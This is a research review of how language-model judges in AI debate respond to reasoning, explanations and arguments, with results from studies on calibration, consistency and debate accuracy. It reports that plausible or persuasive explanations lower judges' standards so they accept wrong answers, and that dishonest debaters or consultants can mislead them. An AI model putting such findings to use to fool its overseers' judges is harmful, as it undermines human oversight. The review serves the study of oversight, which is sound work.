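The results varied by subject. In history and on moral disputes, reasoning barely changed accuracy and often lowered it, while confidence in wrong answers rose considerably. The largest increases in this confidence were mainly in scientific subjects, which would also include many questions about mechanisms.

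Models that reason at length by default have the same problem. In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) gave six such models and three ordinary ones up to 21,500 multiple-choice questions. After each model had reasoned, the researchers added the words "So, the answer is" and measured the probability it gave each option. All nine models were overconfident.

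The researchers also looked for words and short phrases in the reasoning that predicted high confidence. For one model, phrases such as "looking options" and "options answer" (with small words removed) went with higher confidence but were unrelated to whether the answer was right. This suggests that a judge's wording can affect its confidence regardless of how good its reasoning is.

They then told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to confidence. Calibration improved for seven of the nine models. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that this works without reducing performance, but one model's accuracy dropped from 62% to 25% as its calibration error fell from 0.245 to 0.079. Telling models to use the phrases, which should have worsened calibration, also improved it for five of the nine. The improvement may therefore have come from adding any instruction about wording rather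 than from avoiding those phrases.

### Consistency with and without an explanation

The multiple-choice studies had models answer questions rather than judge answers, although choosing between options resembles choosing between two debaters. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models as judges, using 650 questions with six answers each. Each judge compared every pair of answers to a question twice, with the order swapped. A judge was inconsistent on a pair if its two verdicts conflicted.

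In the main experiment, the judges had to explain themselves before giving a verdict. In a follow-up, they were told to give only the verdict. The table shows results for six of the judges on the harder set, in which one model wrote all six answers to a question, so the answers were close in quality.

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, explaining first | Inconsistent pairs, verdict only |
|---|---|---|
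| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% |

On easier pairs, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent when they could not explain first. On harder pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Feng and colleagues think that weaker judges need the explanation while the best ones don't. GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit this account, because it was the second least consistent judge on hard pairs when it explained first, yet became more consistent when it didn't. A simpler explanation for the small change in Gemini 2.5 Pro is that it reasons before replying even when the prompt doesn't ask it to explain.

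A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. If it believes the wind turns the downwind cart's propeller, it could give the same wrong verdict in both orders every time. The researchers found that less consistent judges made more errors on questions with known answers, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9. But this correlation across judges does not show that a particular judge becomes more accurate when a change of prompt makes it more consistent.

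Another variation came closer to explaining before taking a side. The judge wrote its criteria for a good answer once for each question and applied them to every pair of answers. This reduced inconsistent pairs by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues conclude that judges otherwise shift their standards to suit the two answers in front of them. Fixing the standards first prevents this, and writing down an explanation of the mechanism first might too. Still, a criterion such as "the answer should consider how much water the ice displaces" specifies what to look for but not how much water that is.

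### Judges trained to reason

Prompting a judge to reason may work badly because the judge never learned to reason well, in which case training should help. Radharapu and colleagues compared three J1 judges, which developers had trained to reason about verdicts, with the same models before that training. Both versions reasoned before giving a verdict, so the comparison measures the effect of the training, not of reasoning itself. The table gives calibration errors for stated confidence.

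| Base model | Questions with a correct answer, untrained | Same questions, trained | JudgeBench, untrained | JudgeBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.174 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 0.263 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.113 |
| Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.074 | 0.145 | 0.155 |

Calibration improved clearly in only one of the six comparisons, and the smallest judge became more overconfident on both sets. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the trained and untrained versions were about equally well calibrated, although their accuracy differed. Training a judge to reach better verdicts apparently does not make its confidence in them more accurate.

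The judges' internal activity may have contained better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence did. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a verdict was right from the judge's internal activity at the end of its response. On JudgeBench, the probes had a lower calibration error than stated confidence for all six judges. For the trained 8-billion-parameter judge, the error fell from 0.263 to 0.135. On RewardBench, where the judges were usually right, the probes' estimates were too low and did worse than stated confidence. Training the probes also required thousands of verdicts with known answers, and such answers may not exist for the questions people most want a debate to settle.

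Training has mixed effects on consistency as well. Feng and colleagues tested JudgeLRM, two judges trained by reinforcement learning to reason before ruling. On hard pairs, the larger judge was inconsistent 64% of the time, compared with 82% for its base model, while the smaller was inconsistent 76% of the time, compared with 69% for its base model. Two M-Prometheus judges, built on the same kinds of base model but trained on examples of assessments, did better at both sizes, with rates of 53% and 49%. gpt-oss-120b, a model with adjustable reasoning effort, became more consistent at higher settings. Extra reasoning can therefore make a capable judge more consistent, but training a judge to reason is not the most reliable way to achieve consistency.

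### When the judge has just read a debate

Unlike most of these judges, a debate judge already has other models' reasoning to read. Kenton and colleagues tested debate judges in 2024, using models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges normally read the debate and gave only an answer. When the prompt told them to write out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy did not change significantly in some cases and tended to fall in others.

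The researchers had not expected this. They suggest that a weaker judge, once it starts writing its own reasoning, disregards better reasoning from the stronger debaters. In the ice puzzle, a judge might read a correct account of displaced water, then write its own account about the air bubble and rule on that basis. If so, the harm should be greatest when the debaters know much more than the judge, which is when a debate is supposed to be useful. The researchers did not test this explanation, and their judges reasoned after the debate. A judge that wrote its account before reading any arguments might be less likely to revise it, or might identify sooner where a debater's account differs.

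### How a one-sided essay shifts later ratings

Text that a judge has written can also affect its later ratings when the text is not reasoning. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a positive essay about Vladimir Putin, a negative one, or one about the normal distribution in statistics. They then told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should not base its answers on the essay, and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales.

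The ratings shifted in the direction of the essays. In the first experiment, which used 150 conversations, ratings were about one standard deviation higher after a positive essay than after the unrelated one, and about one lower after a negative essay, using the standard deviation of all the ratings combined.

The second experiment, with 900 conversations, varied whether the model seemed to have a choice. The model was either ordered to write a particular essay or told that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The gap between the positive and negative groups was 1.76 standard deviations after an order and 2.32 after an apparent choice. Another model rated the essays, and differences in their quality did not explain the effect of choice.

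Lehr and colleagues see a parallel with people, who change their attitudes more after arguing for a position they feel they chose. They accept that part of the shift could have a simpler cause, a language model's tendency to continue in the tone of the preceding text. This tendency could account for most of the shift, since about three-quarters of the gap appeared even when the model had no choice.

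Cummins and colleagues make this objection in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They report that an essay's tone shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote the essay, and that small, apparently irrelevant features of a prompt can have large effects. In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data invalidate this evidence and that they never claimed the model was sentient.

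The dispute is mostly about whether GPT-4o has something like a self, and a judge's reliability doesn't depend on the answer. Either way, a one-sided text moved the model's later ratings, even though the model had an explicit instruction to ignore it. A judge that begins by listing reasons for one debater's answer could drift towards that answer in the same way, and telling it to stay impartial may not prevent this.

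The experiment can't show whether such drift makes judges less accurate, because an opinion of Putin has no agreed right answer. It also didn't include a balanced essay on Putin's record, which would have been the most useful comparison here. If ratings after a balanced essay had stayed close to those after the essay on statistics, one-sidedness would be the likely cause of the shift. Writing about Putin would be enough to cause a shift if the balanced essay had moved the ratings too.

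### Prompts that ask for reasons and prompts that ask for a mechanism

None of these experiments asked a judge to explain neutrally how something works before taking a side. Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation leading to a judgment, and Fu and colleagues asked for the steps of a solution. Feng and colleagues asked for a comparison of two answers on qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, depth and creativity, and Lehr and colleagues asked for a case for one view. In people, giving reasons and explaining mechanisms can affect confidence differently, so results for one kind of prompt may not hold for the other.

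For the ice puzzle, the prompts might look like this:

| What the judge writes first | Possible instruction |
|---|---|
| Reasons | Explain which debater is right, then give your verdict. |
| A solution | Work out step by step whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same, then give your verdict. |
| A mechanism | Describe what determines how much water floating ice displaces, and what happens to that water as the ice melts. Do not say who is right. |

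A judge that follows the last instruction would give its verdict only in reply to a second prompt. Its explanation can't be completely neutral, because a full and correct account of the displaced water implies that the level stays the same. The mechanism prompt differs most from the solution prompt when the judge only partly understands the mechanism. A judge working out an answer can skip a step it doesn't know. If it is asked to describe the mechanism, it has been told to write that step down, and it may leave a visible gap or write something false.

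Scores would probably also narrow if the prompt asked the judge to explain a mechanism, since the narrowing seems to follow from committing to any one piece of reasoning. It is harder to predict whether confidence would still rise more on wrong answers. A gap in the explanation might hold confidence down, but a fluent false explanation might raise it as much as a list of reasons does.

More importantly, none of these experiments tested the fourth premise itself by having a judge explain something, lowering its confidence that way, and then checking its verdicts. Where researchers compared confidence with and without reasoning, confidence was higher with reasoning. This counts against the third premise, at least for ordinary chain of thought and for confidence measured from token probabilities. These results don't show what a judge would do after an explanation that made it less sure.

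The test questions are another limitation. RewardBench and MT-Bench mostly measure agreement with people's preferences between chatbot answers, and many of their questions aren't about how things work. The JudgeBench pairs are better suited because one answer is objectively right, but they weren't chosen to pair a surprising truth with a plausible falsehood, as the ice puzzle does.

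## When the judge is given an explanation, and when it must first work out its own

A debate judge can reach a verdict without explaining anything, because the debaters supply the explanations. Recent studies suggest that reading an explanation mostly changes how readily a judge accepts answers, right or wrong, rather than giving it the understanding it lacked. That may be a reason to make the judge write its own explanation. Working out its own answer first helps a judge that can get the question right, but debate is meant for questions the judge often can't answer correctly.

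### The same answer with and without an explanation

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges that can read images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question about it and a proposed answer. It had to rate the answer as definitely correct, probably correct, probably incorrect or definitely incorrect. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong. The researchers varied only the explanation shown with each answer.

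Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. When a plain justification came with the answer, they rejected 29.7%. Deliberately persuasive arguments had no more effect (29.9%). The judges also rejected fewer of the right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and doesn't reflect most of the change.

In one control, generic text that could have accompanied any image made the judges slightly more likely to reject an answer. In the other, an explanation taken from a different question made them reject 74.5% of the wrong answers and 54.0% of the right ones. So judges don't accept an answer just because it comes with text, and the explanation has to support it. The second control also suggests that judges will often reject a right answer if they can't connect the explanation to it.

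Even when judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time once it came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% for generic text. The effect was largest in the open models, whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points when they had a justification to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when given a justification.

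### Criterion and discriminability

A judge might accept more wrong answers because it has become worse at telling right from wrong, or because it has lowered its standard for accepting any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates these two causes. It assumes that every answer seems right to the judge to some degree, that right answers seem more so on average, and that the judge accepts any answer for which this degree is above a cut-off.

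Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative criterion means that the judge leans towards accepting. If W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

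d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. Without explanations, W is 42.4% and R is 23.3%. Their z-values are −0.19 and −0.73, so discriminability is 0.54 and the criterion is −0.46. The table shows the results of the same calculation for the average rates in the other conditions.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Discriminability | Criterion |
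|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| The reasoning that led to the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| An explanation of a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The criterion varies widely from row to row, while discriminability hardly changes. Cai and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they calculated both for each judge separately. A plain justification shifted the criterion by −0.39 on average and discriminability by +0.04. The uncertainty interval for the change in discriminability runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so the study can't rule out a useful improvement, but it gives little reason to expect one.

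How much a shift in criterion matters depends on the kind of debate. A judge that checks a single proposed solution will accept more flawed work if its criterion loosens. In a debate between two opposing answers, both sides give explanations, so a general readiness to accept should largely cancel out. The judge then has to rely on its discriminability, which the explanations did not clearly improve.

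These judges checked answers against images, and most of the questions were not about mechanisms. The result could be different for an explanation of why the water level stays the same when a floating ice cube melts, since the explanation can contain the fact that the judge lacks.

### Judges that already know the answer

The researchers also wrote wrong answers to 70 easy questions. When the judges answered these questions themselves, they were right 93.2% of the time. Yet they rejected only 84% of the wrong answers when given no explanation, and 77% when given a persuasive argument. Eleven of the 14 judges accepted more wrong answers when given an argument. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly itself, but its rejection rate still fell by about 6 percentage points when it was given the arguments.

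A judge can therefore have the right answer available and not use it. This resembles the potemkin results, where models defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it. So even a judge that could explain a mechanism correctly might not use that knowledge when it read someone else's account.

An obvious remedy is to tell the judge to work out its own answer before checking the proposed one. Cai and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction to do this to the prompt for ten of the judges, and compared it with other one-sentence instructions. The table shows average results with persuasive arguments, and the discriminability and criterion they imply.

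| Set-up | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Discriminability | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument shown | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Argument shown, no extra instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| "Work out your own answer first" | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |
| "Be conservative about accepting" | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| "Summarise the explanation first" | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 | −0.94 |

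The instructions in the table are paraphrases. Having the judge answer first raised the rejection of wrong answers by 13% in relative terms, from 24.4% to 27.5%, while telling it to be conservative raised it by 25%. Neither restored the rejection rate the judges had without an argument. Answering first did not change discriminability, so on average it seems to have worked as a mild form of the instruction to be conservative.

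However, this was a weak test of an independent attempt, because the argument was already in the prompt when the judge was supposed to work out its own answer. The standard prompt also asked only for a verdict, so some judges may never have written an answer down.

The change also varied between judges. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the ten at answering the questions, went from rejecting 30.8% of wrong answers to rejecting 37.4%, while its rejection rate for right answers barely changed. Gemma 3 4B, the worst, rejected about 10 percentage points more of both right and wrong answers. Perhaps making its own attempt first improves a judge's verdicts only if that attempt is likely to succeed, but two judges are not enough to establish this.

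### Weak and strong judges reading long reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten judges rule on answers with and without seeing the reasoning that produced them. The judges gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning of their own. The table covers 500 factual questions answered by a small model, Qwen3-8B, which got only 23.2% right. The paper reports shares of all answers, which the table converts to shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

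| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, answer only | Wrong answers rejected, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% | 14.3% | 15.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.5% | 71.4% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 54.9% | 76.6% | 8.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 92.4% | 9.5% | 44.0% |

The weak judge accepted almost everything once it could read the reasoning. Two of the three strong judges became much stricter and more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy, for example, rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. Tu and colleagues infer that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning to find errors, but they also warn that judges can become too sceptical.

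More than three-quarters of these answers were wrong, so becoming stricter would have raised a judge's accuracy even if it had found no errors. If half the answers had been right, Claude's rejection rates would have made it 81% accurate without the reasoning and 74% with it. DeepSeek-V3.1 would have improved from 73% to 76%. By the formula above, discriminability was lower with the reasoning for all ten judges, although some of the drops are small enough to be due to chance. Here too, the main change was in the criterion, which became stricter for some judges and more lenient for others.

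The same problem had the opposite effect on a set of school mathematics questions, where 94% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it could read the reasoning, because it accepted 99% of the answers.

When the reasoning came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, all the judges, including the strong ones, accepted more answers. This setup is closer to a debate, where the debaters know more than the judge. Judges also responded to how coherent the reasoning was. Adding true but irrelevant statements to the start of the reasoning cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers were the same. An honest debater who gives a correct but rambling explanation might lose for a similar reason.

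### Whether good solvers are good judges

If solving a question and judging answers to it drew on the same understanding, a judge should do better on the questions it can solve. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Before You Judge* with 11 judges on 21 tasks. Models that solved more questions were generally better judges overall. But the judges tended to approve any answer, so they did well when the answer was right. Answers are more likely to be right on easy questions, which the judges could also solve.

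The researchers therefore measured the link question by question, after accounting for whether the judged answer was right. Of the 33 correlations, one for each judge on each of three sets of questions, 25 were below 0.3 and none exceeded 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard academic questions, even judges as large as Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60% at recognising another model's wrong answer to a question they had solved themselves. This agrees with the result on easy image questions.

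Lin and colleagues then gave each judge the answer it had written before seeing anyone else's, as a reference. This tests the effect of an independent attempt much better than adding a sentence to the prompt does. The correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5.

A stronger correlation doesn't mean better judging, because a judge that compares everything with its own answer will be right when that answer is right. On MMLU-Pro, the method beat ordinary judging only for models that could solve more than half of the questions, and Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ elsewhere. They also warn that a wrong reference can make a judge reject a right answer.

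The limit is stricter in a debate between two opposing answers. Suppose a judge would pick the right answer 60% of the time by itself. If it always sides with the debater who agrees with its own answer, it will still be right 60% of the time after the debate.

### Debates with model judges

The best-known result in favour of debate with model judges comes from an older paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters, but not the judges, could read. Model judges were right 48% of the time without help, 54% after questioning a single consultant who argued for an assigned answer, and 76% after a debate. Human judges were right 60%, 78% and 88% of the time in the same conditions.

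The judges in this experiment lacked facts about the story, which the debaters could supply in quotations that a program had checked against the text. A judge told to explain the story first would have had nothing to base an explanation on. The result is good evidence that debate can transfer information, but much weaker evidence about judges that have all the facts and misunderstand how they fit together.

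Later studies let the judge see the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming tasks and visual puzzles. In three of five pairings, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right ones they rejected stayed about the same. Unlike a plain justification, an independent critic can help a judge tell right solutions from wrong ones.

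The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge at recognising right solutions, and the judges often stopped checking solutions themselves. The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. gpt-oss-20B had done so in 82% of the verdicts reviewed when it heard only from the proposer, but in 31% when a critic also took part, often summarising what the critic had said instead. In the three successful pairings, the judges kept checking in at least 91% of the debates reviewed.

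This is the most direct evidence that a judge can read an explanation instead of working out its own, and that it loses something when it does. But the study had only five pairings, and in both failures the critic was also too weak to help, so the study can't separate the two causes.

It is also unclear how much further argument helps. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and that rebuttals added nothing. In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that an extra reply from the proposer did help, especially with a weakened judge. With the reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge was without it. The findings may differ because Kenton and colleagues measured the effect while debaters were training against the judge.

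Carro and colleagues come closest to testing an honest debater with a surprising answer. Their debates covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, including supersonic passenger aircraft. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. The model judges first answered without special preparation. In another condition, the researchers added a false general belief to the judge's instructions, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

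| Judge | No added belief, before | No added belief, after | False belief, before | False belief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Debate corrected some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 held the false belief even more firmly after reading the honest debater's case. Claude improved from 11% to 21% after talking to a single consultant, but consultants also misled it more often when its starting belief was true. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* likewise reports that a lone consultant who is wrong can sharply reduce a model judge's accuracy, and that debate gives steadier results.

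A belief written into the judge's instructions is a poor substitute for a real misunderstanding, because the judge may know that Concorde flew and only be playing the part it was given. The results without an added belief avoid this problem, but those judges were mostly right at the start, so the honest debater had few of them to persuade.

### Explaining first when the truth is surprising

Imagine an honest debater who has to defend the claim that the melting ice cube leaves the water level unchanged, or that a cart can outrun the wind that drives it. The judge leans towards the other answer. If it weighs the arguments separately from its starting view, then

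odds after the debate = odds before the debate × strength of the arguments

If the arguments together favour the truth by six to one, the judge will rule for the honest debater if it initially gave the surprising answer more than a one-in-seven chance (about 14%) of being true. The figures below are invented.

| State of the judge before the debate | Chance it gives the truth, before | Chance it gives the truth, after |
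|---|---|---|
| Leans heavily towards the intuitive answer | 10% | 40% |
| The same judge, after getting stuck on its explanation | 50% | 86% |
| Leans less heavily towards the intuitive answer | 20% | 60% |
| The same judge, after writing a fluent false explanation | 8% | 34% |

Explaining first helps the honest debater win in the first pair of rows and makes it lose in the second. It matters a great deal which case is more common, and the evidence so far is not encouraging. Models rarely get stuck the way people do, and reasoning before an answer usually raises their measured confidence. Tu and colleagues also had models judge their own answers just after writing them. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers, almost the same share as when it read them as an outside judge, although only 36.6% were right. A judge may therefore trust its own explanation about as readily as one it is given.

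Getting stuck while explaining also makes a judge easier to mislead on the many questions whose intuitive answer is true. Explaining helps the judge tell true answers from false ones only if it gets stuck more often when its intuition is wrong.

The formula also leaves out the possibility that writing an explanation changes how well the judge reads the arguments. A judge that has written that the cube displaces water according to its size can see that the honest debater says weight instead. It could then test that step with a cube of known weight. This judge is using its explanation as a list of points to check, which is close to what the successful judges did in the programming and puzzle debates. But a judge that treats its explanation as the reference answer will mark the honest debater wrong for disagreeing with it.

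The instructions should therefore tell the judge to find the first step where its explanation and a debater's differ, and to test that step by calculation or with a simple case. The debaters could also see the judge's explanation, which would let the honest one address the judge's exact mistake. But the dishonest one would learn just as much from it, and Carro and colleagues hid the judges' starting beliefs from both debaters.

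Another option is to have a separate copy of the judge write the explanation and answer the question without seeing the debate. The judge would read only the debate, so the explanation could not commit it to a side. If their answers differed, the case would go to a person. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement, and it could miss errors that the judge and its copy share. For example, if both accept the story about the air bubble, and the honest debater does not change the judge's answer, they will give the same wrong answer and no person will see the case.
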